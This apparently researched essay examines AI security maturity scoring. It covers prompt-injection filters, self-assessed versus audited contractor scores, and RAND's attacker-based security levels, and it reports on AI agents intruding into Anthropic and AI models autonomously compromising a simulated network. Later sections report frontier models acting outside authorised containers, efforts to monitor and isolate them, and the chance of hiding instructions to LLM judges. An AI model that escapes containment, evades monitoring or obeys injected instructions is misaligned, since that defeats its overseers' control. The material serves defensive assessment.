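### Flaws without a single fix

Suppose a tester finds that the order tool skips the identity check for cancelled orders. A developer can fix the code, add a test to catch the mistake if it returns, and close the report. If the tester instead finds a message that gets past the filter, the retailer can block that message, but an attacker may succeed with different wording.

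Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research at NIST, told Goldman that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Limiting what the order tool can return can still prevent data leaks, because the limit doesn't depend on recognising a malicious prompt. Vassilev recommends that businesses keep updating their guardrails, search for new attacks themselves and prepare to limit the damage from those that succeed. The aim is to make new exploits difficult and expensive to find.

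Penetration test data are consistent with this difference. CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) reports that firms fixed only 38% of the high-risk flaws that the security company Cobalt found in applications built on language models, the lowest rate for any type of application. The low rate doesn't show how much of the problem is technical, because while some of these flaws may have been hard to fix, others may have been the model provider's responsibility or belonged to a team without the time or experience to fix them.

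Cobalt also rated 32% of its findings in AI systems as high risk. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026) gives an overall figure of 12%, while CSO Online gives 13%. The gap is large either way, but it partly reflects how testers rate unfamiliar flaws, and Cobalt has a commercial interest because it sells the tests.

SAMM's Defect Management practice can be useful here with some changes. An assessor could look at how quickly the retailer updates its filter after a successful attack, whether it retests with new wording, and how much a successful attacker could reach. The usual measure, the share of reported flaws a firm has fixed, is less informative here because the retailer could block every message its testers reported and have a 100% fix rate while the filter still missed nearly 2% of new attacks. The number of hours a skilled tester needs to find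 another successful attack would be better evidence, and closer to Vassilev's aim.

### A model that changes under its customer

The retailer rents its model, so the provider can replace or adjust it while the retailer's code, instructions and filter stay exactly the same. Suppose 2% of attacks get past the filter, and the model follows one in ten of those. The overall success rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.002, \text{ or } 0.2\%$$

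If the provider releases an update that makes the model better at following instructions, the model might follow three in ten malicious ones. The success rate would triple to 0.6% even though the retailer had changed nothing. An update could just as easily make the model more resistant, but the retailer wouldn't know which had happened until it tested the assistant again.

Online software services also change without their customers' involvement. But when the retailer installs a software library itself, it can usually stay on a known version and read a list of changes before updating. Some model providers offer fixed versions too, although a customer may eventually have to move to a newer one. A list of changes would be less helpful for a model, because its developers can't fully describe how a new round of training has changed its behaviour.

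Maturity models could adapt to provider updates fairly easily by reserving the higher levels for firms that record which model version they tested, require the provider to notify them of updates, and repeat their attack tests after each one. A firm's maturity level may remain accurate after an update because its routines haven't changed, but any conclusion about the assistant's security is out of date until the firm has tested the new version.

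If the provider updates its model every two months, an annual assessment covers one version out of about six. The retailer would do better to spend some of the assessment money on a smaller automated test that it can run after every update.

### Control split between two firms

The provider has most of the influence over how readily the model follows a malicious instruction, while the retailer controls what the assistant can do afterwards, so neither can secure the product alone. Software firms already divide responsibility similarly with their cloud providers, and Booth and colleagues recommend extending this to AI. The buyer and the producers of the model and the system would agree on who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest that it has done its part.

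Such an agreement helps prevent gaps, but the product can still be insecure even if both firms follow good processes. The provider might test its model thoroughly without any tools attached. The retailer might test the order tool thoroughly with ordinary requests, assuming the provider has dealt with prompt injection. Both firms could honestly earn high maturity levels even though nobody had tried a prompt injection against the finished assistant.

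Averaging the two firms' levels wouldn't reveal this. A maturity model should include supplier checks and require tests of the complete product. But the retailer's level would still cover only the work that the retailer does or can check, and a small customer may have little chance of persuading a large provider to show it more.

The order-records rule reduces this dependence because the protection then comes mainly from ordinary code that the retailer writes, reviews and tests. This makes the retailer's own maturity level better evidence about the assistant.

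## How far can scores that organisations give themselves be trusted?

The retailer's maturity level is good evidence about its assistant only if the retailer has judged itself accurately. The AI maturity models are too new for many firms to have both a self-assessed result and an outside one. US defence contracting offers an older comparison. Contractors there have scored their own cybersecurity for several years, and outside assessors have later rescored some of them.

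### A score from −203 to 110

Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must implement the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a relative of the SP 800-53 catalogue. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) describes how they assess themselves against these requirements and report a score to a Defense Department system. A firm starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it hasn't fully implemented, depending on how much damage the gap could do. If $d_i$ is the deduction for requirement $i$, then

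$$\text{Score} = 110 - \sum_{i \text{ missing}} d_i$$

The deductions total 313, so the lowest possible score is 110 − 313 = −203. Suppose three contractors each lack 20 requirements.

| Missing requirements | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 worth 1 point each | 20 | 90 |
| 10 worth 5 points, 4 worth 3 and 6 worth 1 | 68 | 42 |
| 20 worth 5 points each | 100 | 10 |

A simple count would put all three at 82%. The weights give them different scores, which is an advantage over a percentage of AICM's controls. But the scale is easy to misread, because a contractor with a score of 0 has still kept 203 of the 313 points, or 65%.

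### MORSECORP and LOGZONE

MORSECORP, a software company in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. Until that month it had no consolidated written plan explaining how its systems met the requirements. A consultant told MORSECORP in July 2022 that its score was −142, but the company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. MORSECORP admitted all this in a settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

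Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that the consultant had found 78% of the 110 requirements unmet, which is about 86. The company lost 252 points for these, or 2.9 each, almost exactly the average deduction for all 110. So the gaps weren't concentrated in minor requirements.

LOGZONE, a logistics firm in Alabama, reported a perfect score of 110, and government assessors later gave it −170. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* says that the claims against LOGZONE are only allegations and that liability has not been determined.

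In the settlement agreement, the Justice Department dates LOGZONE's score to 13 October 2021 and the government's to 2 February 2024, nearly 28 months later. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) gives the same months and years but describes the interval as "less than four months". LOGZONE's security could have deteriorated a good deal between the two assessments, so part of the difference in scores might not have existed when it scored itself. However, the government alleges that LOGZONE was already failing to implement required controls in May 2021.

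| Firm | Date | Who assessed it | Score | Share of the 313 points kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | January 2021 | Itself | 104 | 98% |
| MORSECORP | July 2022 | A consultant | −142 | 19% |
| MORSECORP | June 2023 | A third party | 57 | 83% |
| LOGZONE | October 2021 | Itself | 110 | 100% |
| LOGZONE | February 2024 | Government assessors | −170 | 11% |

The score of 57 comes from JD Supra, and the date given is when MORSECORP submitted it. We can't tell from the scores alone whether MORSECORP fixed a great deal in the 11 months after the consultant's report or the two outside assessors judged the same things differently.

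These cases show how wrong a self-assessed score can be, but not the typical size of the error. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) ranks LOGZONE's gap among the largest in public enforcement cases of this kind, and prosecutors have little reason to pursue a firm that reported 90 and deserved 85. To estimate the typical error, government assessors would need to rescore a random sample of contractors.

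A new rule could produce something close to that. The Pentagon created its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme in 2019 to verify contractors' claims. DefenseScoop reported that firms handling this kind of information would need certification from an outside assessor from November 2026. If the Pentagon published the average difference between firms' last self-reported scores and their first certified ones, other buyers could use it to estimate how much to discount a self-assessment.

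### Why outside assessors gave higher SAMM scores

In the SAMM benchmark, by contrast, outsiders gave organisations higher scores than the organisations gave themselves. OWASP reports that this surprised people with long experience of the model, who had expected organisations to overrate themselves.

This is weak evidence that organisations score themselves modestly, because at most five of the 30 assessments were self-assessments. OWASP also compared groups of assessments, whereas MORSECORP and LOGZONE each had both a self-assessed score and an outside one.

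OWASP offers several explanations. Teams tend to treat an outside assessment as an audit and prepare for it, and they can improve some things quickly by adopting a tool, such as a password and key manager. Some organisations assess themselves and fix what they find before inviting an outside assessor. A team can also raise a low score without much progress by hurriedly writing a policy or a training course.

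The second explanation is the most convincing, because it would produce higher outside scores even if every assessor were accurate. OWASP could test it by comparing the self-assessed and outside scores of each organisation that has both, along with the dates of the assessments.

Company size may also distort comparisons between self-assigned and outside scores. Small companies score lower in the benchmark and are probably less likely to pay for an outside assessor. Suppose small firms should score 0.8 on average but give themselves 1.2, while outside assessors correctly give large firms 1.5. The outside scores would be 0.3 higher on average, even though the small firms had overstated theirs by half.

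A survey cited by Fucci and colleagues is weak evidence that organisations score themselves generously. Twenty Norwegian public-sector organisations answered a questionnaire based on BSIMM and reported an average of 44 activities out of 112, or 39%. BSIMM's assessors found about 37% at the mostly large firms in BSIMM15. The Norwegian organisations may have been unusually good at software security, but they may also have counted activities that a BSIMM assessor would not have.

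Some organisations underrate themselves as well. In its presentation on the benchmark, OWASP notes that self-assessments scored much lower for Verification, the function that covers testing and review. One possible reason is that the people answering didn't know about all the testing their colleagues do.

### One company seen from five roles

Fucci and colleagues conducted their SAMM survey at a financial software company whose testers ran penetration tests or manual tests, as well as sophisticated automated ones, on most applications. The developers didn't seem to be aware of this testing.

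Most groups also rated their own work higher than others did. Managers rated the company higher on strategy and policy than any other group did, although these practices got some of the lowest ratings overall. Operations staff gave the lowest ratings for most practices, except the ones they were responsible for. Vanity could explain this pattern, but people also know more about their own work than about anyone else's. The company's score therefore depends on who fills in the form, even if everyone answers honestly.

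The survey included eight developers but only two people from operations and one architect, so the "architects' view" is one person's opinion.

The researchers also asked respondents how easy each question was and how confident they felt in their answers. Confident answers gave higher ratings for nearly every practice, generally by about half a point. Fucci and colleagues suggest filtering out unconfident answers and answers to questions that respondents found difficult, to get a more reliable assessment. Doing so would have raised this company's score, but nothing in the study shows that the confident answers were more accurate. Managers and architects found the questions harder than people in other roles did, yet reported more confidence. Respondents left at least a third of the questions about ease and confidence blank.

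### Ignorance, ambiguity and incentives

A self-assessed score can be wrong because the respondent doesn't know the facts, can't tell which answer matches them, or has a reason to inflate the score.

| Cause | Likely effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Too high or too low | Developers who don't know that testers run penetration tests |
| Ambiguity | Scatter in both directions | Two people who disagree about whether seven applications out of ten is "most" |
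| Incentives | Too high, if a high score wins business | A supplier that rounds a partial safeguard up to a "yes" |

Asking more people helps with ambiguity, because their errors partly cancel out, but it helps much less with incentives, because they all work for the same firm.

MORSECORP's original score of 104 could have come from ignorance, a misreading of the requirements or a wish to keep the contracts. Ignorance no longer explains why the company left the score in place after the consultant's report in July 2022. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) reports that the company's head of security, who brought the case as a whistleblower, alleged that he had raised his concerns with senior executives several times.

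The financial incentive to overstate a score can be strong. LOGZONE's settlement was about 74% of what the Navy had paid it under the two contracts. A firm that could win such work only by overstating its score would keep about a quarter of the revenue, before its costs, even after being caught. If one such firm in ten were caught, the average penalty would be only about 7% of revenue. Firms also risk their reputations and future contracts, so the deterrent is larger than this, but it still depends heavily on the chance of being caught.

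For AI products, ignorance is probably the worst of the three. An employee can start using an AI tool with only a browser and an email address, and a supplier can add an AI feature to a product that the firm approved years ago. The retailer's inventory omitted the agent that somebody in marketing set up. OWASP found in the SAMM benchmark that data catalogues were uncommon even among teams with strict security practices, so many firms would also struggle to work out what data an unknown tool could reach.

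Suppose the retailer lists ten AI tools and has the right controls on nine of them. Staff also use ten unlisted tools with no controls at all. The real coverage is

$$\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{10}{20} = 45\%$$

On SAMM's scale, the retailer would honestly answer "most or all" and score 1. The correct answer is "some", which scores 0.25.

If the retailer searches for hidden tools and finds five of the ten, its known coverage falls to nine out of 15, or 60%, and its score halves to 0.5, even though it knows more and is probably safer. A manager whose bonus depends on the score would be better off not searching, so this incentive makes hidden tools more likely to stay hidden.

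### What evidence rules and outside assessors can fix

Evidence rules, such as the SANS cap on undocumented answers, help most with ambiguity and wishful thinking. A respondent who has to attach a log or a test result will notice if there isn't one. But the kind of evidence matters, because a firm can write a policy in an afternoon. These rules also don't help with tools that nobody has listed, because nobody will be asked to document them.

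Outside assessment addresses incentives more directly, provided the buyer sees the result. The Defense Department's system still showed a score of 104 for MORSECORP after an outside assessment had given the company −142. Crowell & Moring note that no rule expressly required the company to update its score after an outside assessment, but they warn contractors not to ignore a large difference between the two scores.

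They also advise contractors to consider commissioning such assessments under attorney-client privilege, so that the findings are harder to use against them. This is sensible for a contractor, but it could leave customers relying on an old self-assessment while a worse result is kept confidential. Customers could address this with a contract term requiring the assessor to send them the result directly.

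Outside assessors differ in skill, as OWASP notes, and they see the firm after it has had time to prepare. Unlike an automated grader such as Valid-AI-ted, they can inspect a system instead of a description of it, but whether they do depends on the type of assessment the buyer asks for.

### Scoring defences against known attacks

A more ambitious remedy is to calculate the score from records that engineers produce anyway, such as configuration files and test results. Three papers from 2026 propose versions of this. In each, a person or a language model first judges the evidence, and a program then applies fixed rules to those judgements.

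Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, start from the attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS and the defences that ATLAS lists for each. They link the defences to 62 controls, and an assessor scores each control from 0 to 3 by inspecting specified files. Some controls are mandatory for a defence and others are alternatives to one another, so

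$$\text{Strength of defence} = \min(\text{weakest mandatory control},\ \text{strongest alternative})$$

They divide the defences against each technique into core and optional ones. The program then rates how feasible the technique is for an attacker.

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (easiest) | At least one core defence scores 0 |
| 2 | Every core defence scores at least 1, but one scores only 1 or an optional defence scores 0 |
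| 1 | Every core defence scores at least 2, but one scores only 2 or an optional defence scores only 1 |
| 0 (hardest) | Every core defence scores 3 and every optional one at least 2 |

An attacker might try to copy a model by querying it. The core defences might be access control and a limit on queries, with monitoring optional. If the model provider scores 3 for access control, 1 for query limits and 2 for monitoring, the attack is at level 2. Without any query limit, the attack would be at level 3, however good the access control. This scoring avoids the problem with SAMM's averages, where a high score for one practice can hide the absence of another.

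The researchers used a solver to check the rules for contradictions. It found none in 302 checks, which confirmed, for example, that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the levels match what real attackers can do. The levels also depend on how people link controls to defences. When Huang and colleagues made every linked control mandatory, all 54 techniques were rated level 3 for all five projects they studied, and improving the controls didn't change the levels.

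Those five projects were open-source, and the assessor could check only 15 of the 62 controls from public files. The assessor scored a control 0 if the files contained no evidence of it. A second assessor rescored two of the projects, KServe and vLLM, which are both software for running AI models, to test whether the scores were repeatable. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%), agreeing on 11 of 15 controls for vLLM but only 7 of 15 for KServe.

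In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. That difference carries the largest penalty under the rules, since one core defence at 0 puts a technique at level 3. Huang and colleagues expect such disagreements to have little effect, because all but one were by a single point. Recalculating the levels from the second assessor's scores would show how much they matter.

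The researchers also tested a real change by adding an automatic list of software components and an automatic security scan to their own copies of KServe and vLLM. In each project, one technique out of 54 moved from level 1 to level 0. The method therefore responds to engineering work, though modest work changes the scores only slightly. The recorded evidence for each addition was a configuration file, which can show that a scan is set up but not that anyone fixes what it finds.

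### Giving stronger evidence more credit

In AgentStripes, the model that rates one release of an AI agent, Naik and colleagues instead multiply each capability's rating, from 0 to 3, by a credit for how well the evidence supports it. The table shows what a capability contributes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evidence | Credit | Adequate safeguard (rating 2) | Strong safeguard (rating 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
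| Documentation | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| The developer's own test runs | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| A public test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Tests by the assessor or an independent party | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation scores 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one that the assessor can see in the code. With no other check, organisations could gain points by describing their safeguards well. The requirement to demonstrate safety behaviours in actual runs before earning a third stripe limits this. In the trial, 18 of the 30 agents had enough points for three stripes and one had enough for four, but none finished above two.

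The required demonstrations are demanding. For prompt injection, the agent faces at least 20 attacks that its developer hasn't seen, each repeated at least five times, and no injected instruction may trigger a consequential action. Suppose an assistant obeys 2% of such instructions. If all 100 attempts are independent, it has a

$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%$$

chance of passing. If repeating an attack always gives the same result, there are really only 20 attempts and the chance is 67%. The test would therefore catch many weak assistants, but a buyer shouldn't treat a pass as proof that the failure rate is close to zero.

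Nobody has yet tried this part of the model on a real agent, because the trial used only code and documentation. AgentStripes' developers ran the trial themselves, with judges from one family of language models and no human raters. A program checked that each passage the judges quoted was in the file, but not that it supported the rating. The researchers have not yet tested whether an agent's developer could use prompt injection against the assessment by hiding instructions to the judges in the agent's files.

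### From passing an audit to doing the work well

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) covers AI that controls physical machines, such as robots and driverless cars. It breaks ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions. An assessor records the evidence for each, and 26 rules determine whether the organisation meets the requirement. The assessor also scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including monitoring and improvement. Another 17 rules turn these scores into one of five maturity levels, which a program compares with a target based on how much harm a failure could do.

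This method separates meeting a requirement from meeting it well. Surve and colleagues tried it on an invented robotics company with a full set of invented documents. The company met 143 of the 159 requirements (90%), but only 49 of those 143 (34%) reached the "High" assurance category. Under other reasonable definitions of "High", the share ranged from 22% to 46%. The gap illustrates the method but isn't evidence about real firms, because the researchers wrote the company's documents themselves.

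The "High" category is based on the average of three of the five scores, with a threshold of 2.5. A practice scoring 4 for monitoring, 4 for improvement and 0 for coordination across the system would average 2.67 and be rated "High".

The researchers also applied the method to the October 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Public records covered only 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were failures. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, since accident reports concentrate on what went wrong.

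| | Huang and colleagues | Naik and colleagues | Surve and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence | A person | Three language models | A person |
| What happens if evidence is missing | The control scores 0 | The result becomes a range | The maturity averages leave the question out |
| Trial | Five open-source projects | 30 public agents | One invented company and one real accident |
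| Consistency of the judgements | Two people agreed on 18 of 30 scores | High with the same evidence, much lower when it changed | Untested |

How a method handles missing evidence would matter a great deal if firms used it to score themselves. If the method leaves out questions that lack evidence, a firm can raise its average by withholding a bad answer. Scoring them 0 removes that incentive but penalises a firm that does good work without recording it. Reporting a range of scores is the most honest approach, and Naik and colleagues sensibly use the lower end as the headline figure.

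### Estimating what is missing from the list

All three methods begin with somebody choosing which system or documents to assess. The invented robotics company left its communication network out of the scope of its AI management, even though the network carried the robots' stop commands. The researchers knew to look for this omission because they had planted it, but an assessor at a real firm might not.

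To find unlisted AI tools, a firm has to compare its inventory with records that serve some other purpose. Suppose the retailer finds 30 AI tools in its network logs and 20 in its staff's expense claims, with 12 in both. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations from overlaps like this. If appearing in one set of records doesn't affect the chance of appearing in the other, the total is roughly

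$$\frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50$$

The retailer has found 38 different tools, so about 12 more are probably in neither set. The number missing could well be higher, because a free tool on an employee's own phone would not appear in either set. Even so, if the retailer claims that 90% of its listed AI tools have the right controls, the estimate would show a customer that this claim covers only roughly 76% of the tools in use.

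## Are these scores enough for companies that build the most capable models?

The retailer mostly needs to keep out fraudsters, but its model provider may also have to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Anyone who copies a leading model's weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards, and the provider can't take the copy back. A maturity level doesn't show which attackers a firm can withstand, so the provider could reach Level 4 in all twelve AISMM categories and still lose its weights to a determined state.

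### Levels defined by the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, instead bases its five security levels (SLs) on the attacker. It grades attackers by the people, time and money they have for one operation. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop the matching grade of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Typical measures, added to those above |
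|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software updates, strong logins, malware scanning |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good industry practice throughout the firm |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Weights on a few monitored systems, access for few staff, a programme to detect malicious insiders |
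| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Protection for weights while in use, tight limits on outgoing data, strict checks on suppliers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, purpose-built security hardware, heavily guarded sites |

The measures come from an analysis of how somebody might steal the weights. The analysis covers 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Nevo and colleagues estimated how feasible each method is for each grade of attacker.

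Some security measures, such as limits on outgoing data, can work even after an intruder gets in. Copying a terabyte of model weights takes less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second but nearly 12 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team far longer to notice.

RAND's levels are hard to verify directly, because testing a claim of SL5 would require hiring 1,000 people for several years, which nobody will do. Instead, an assessor checks the firm's security measures and infers which attackers they would stop, much as an AISMM assessor infers a maturity level from a few indicators. But a theft can disprove a RAND level without disproving a maturity level. If an amateur steals the weights, the firm wasn't at SL3, but it may still have every routine that its maturity level describes.

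### Work on the highest level

Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Two later projects aim to make it achievable. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, who are working on a technical standard.

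The first revision of the SL5 standard focuses on work that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. Unlike a password policy, which a company can change in a week, physical isolation is hard to add to a finished data centre. A maturity assessment of current routines could miss this problem until the company needed the higher security level.

Some companies had simpler work to do first. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the task force said that developers sometimes still stored model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected developers to move the weights into data centres.

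Protecting the weights also isn't enough if an attacker can learn how to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. These insights are harder to contain than weights because they exist in documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. A developer could therefore need two ratings, one for its weights and a lower one for its ideas.

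### What developers claim, and what outsiders can check

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it came fairly close to naming the kind of attacker its security was meant to stop. It described more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. The standard it was applying excluded states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, recommending SL4 for future models that could fully automate its AI research teams' work. It did not claim to have reached SL4.

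More recent accounts from developers deal largely with a different danger, their own models breaking out. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It used the time to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring, and on 28 August 2026 it restarted a large training run under new requirements.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes similar work. The company extended monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents and kept some high-risk training environments closed until staff could review them. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections and planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

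Some of these measures would also help against theft. A barrier that stops a model from reaching the internet makes it harder for a thief to send the weights out, and a misbehaving agent with access to internal systems resembles RAND's insider. But a reader can't convert a list of improvements into a RAND level without knowing which attacks would still work. For example, two companies could announce the same monitoring system while one still had copies of its weights on laptops.

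Outsiders have trouble getting the information they need to judge this. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic about incidents involving its models and called its reply of 24 August insufficient (Casar, 2026). Casar complained that the company hadn't released the logs or said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

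The last question is close to what a buyer or regulator would need to know. But a public map of those systems would also help an attacker, so Anthropic could have a good reason to leave it out of a reply to a congressman's open letter. An independent auditor could examine the map in confidence and publish a conclusion.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through other companies' business software, under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test its systems. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

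Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputes its significance.

| Question | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was it? | The agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| What did the agents reach? | Sensitive internal data and messages | A limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, with some customer contact and account details, but no customer conversations, source code or weights |
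| Did Cathedral behave properly? | It kept access to data to the minimum | It didn't fully follow the programme's rules or disclose all its activity |
| What does it mean? | Defences lag seriously behind new methods of attack | Cathedral overstated the implications for national security |

If Anthropic is right about the failed attempts, the figure of 12 hours leaves out much of the effort. The test also produced some good news in that case, since the company's own software withstood several days of attack. Anthropic added that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The word "some" leaves open how much the monitoring missed.

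Each company has an interest in its own version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's invitation. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Stamos concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He considers outside applications connected to a company's systems a risk everywhere, but thinks Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

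None of this shows that any security certificate was false, because an auditor can correctly find that a company vets its suppliers even when one of them has a flaw that nobody knows about. But the intrusion shows what an attack test can add, because Cathedral's agents found what an attacker could reach through a supplier.

RAND's level for weights would also not cover most of this incident, because the agents never reached the weights. Its levels for insights are more relevant, since RAND lists communications and documentation among the places insights are found. It is not public whether the messages and transcripts contained any valuable techniques.

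### A hardened network falls in every run

Five weeks after Cathedral's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a more controlled test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks by OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest in a series the institute built in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The network has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in.

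GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. If the runs were independent, and $p$ is its true success rate on this network, the lowest value that fits the result at 95% confidence satisfies

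$$p^{12} = 0.05, \text{ so } p \approx 0.78$$

So the result was probably not luck. But 12 attacks on one network are much weaker evidence about other networks than one attack on each of 12 networks would be.

The test also differed from a real attack. The institute tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so a customer using the public version would not get the same performance. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start.

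The lack of defenders may be the most important of these. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate evaluation's average success rates on three kinds of task.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The newer model was better at getting in but hardly any better at avoiding detection, and an unmonitored network tests only its ability to get in. A company with staff who respond to alarms at night might therefore do better than Zero Energy did. They would still have to respond quickly, because checking alerts the next morning could easily be too late to stop a five-hour attack.

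Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with the institute's result. The two evaluators used different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed threshold. The word matters because OpenAI uses it to define the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The institute thinks its result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models.

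Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Why a fixed level can protect less each year

RAND's grades of attacker depend partly on money, and AI changes what money buys. If AI makes an operation $r$ times cheaper, an attacker with a budget of $B$ can do work that used to cost

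$$B_{\text{old prices}} = rB$$

| Attacker's budget | Equivalent if costs fall tenfold | Equivalent if costs fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (amateur) | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 (opportunist) | $100,000 | $1 million |
| $1 million (criminal gang) | $10 million | $100 million |

If the cost of an attack fell a hundredfold, an opportunist could afford an operation that once required a criminal gang's budget. Many more people could then afford to defeat a provider's safeguards, even if those safeguards and the provider's maturity level stayed the same. Nevo expects AI to increasingly help attackers with fewer resources.

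Nevo and colleagues define RAND's SL3 as stopping a gang with $1 million, so the list of measures it requires has to grow as attacks get cheaper. If a company instead treats SL3 as a fixed list from 2024, the list will protect it less as that happens. A company that claims SL3 should therefore state when it last checked its defences against current attack tools.

The levels are defined by attackers' abilities as well as their money. A state agency can also intercept communications, recruit an employee or send somebody into a building, and a criminal with a good AI model can't do most of these things. Cheaper attacks probably weaken the lower levels most, because attackers at those levels mainly lack skill and time.

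They also weaken some measures more than others. The retailer reviews its assistant's logs monthly, which may have been adequate when a skilled intruder needed weeks. An attack as fast as the quickest run on Zero Energy could finish more than 130 times between two reviews. If data can leave at only one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes nearly 12 days to copy, however skilled the attacker is and however little the attack costs. The order-records rule also works regardless of skill or cost, provided the attacker can't get around or change the code that enforces it.

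Defenders benefit from lower prices too. A company could attack a copy of its own network every week, and at $168 a run the computing would cost less than $9,000 a year. It would still have to pay people to fix what the model found, which is usually the expensive part.

Weak security at one AI developer could also make the others easier to attack, a risk that ordinary software firms don't create for each other in this way. The attacks on Zero Energy required a model without its cyber safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't offer such a model to the public. A thief who copied the weights could try to remove the safeguards and then use the model against other companies, including other AI developers.

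### Outside auditors

Until now, developers have mostly chosen which outsiders examine their security. Two new arrangements in the United States will partly change that.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The White House announced these dates on 3 December, so the first deadline has not passed yet.

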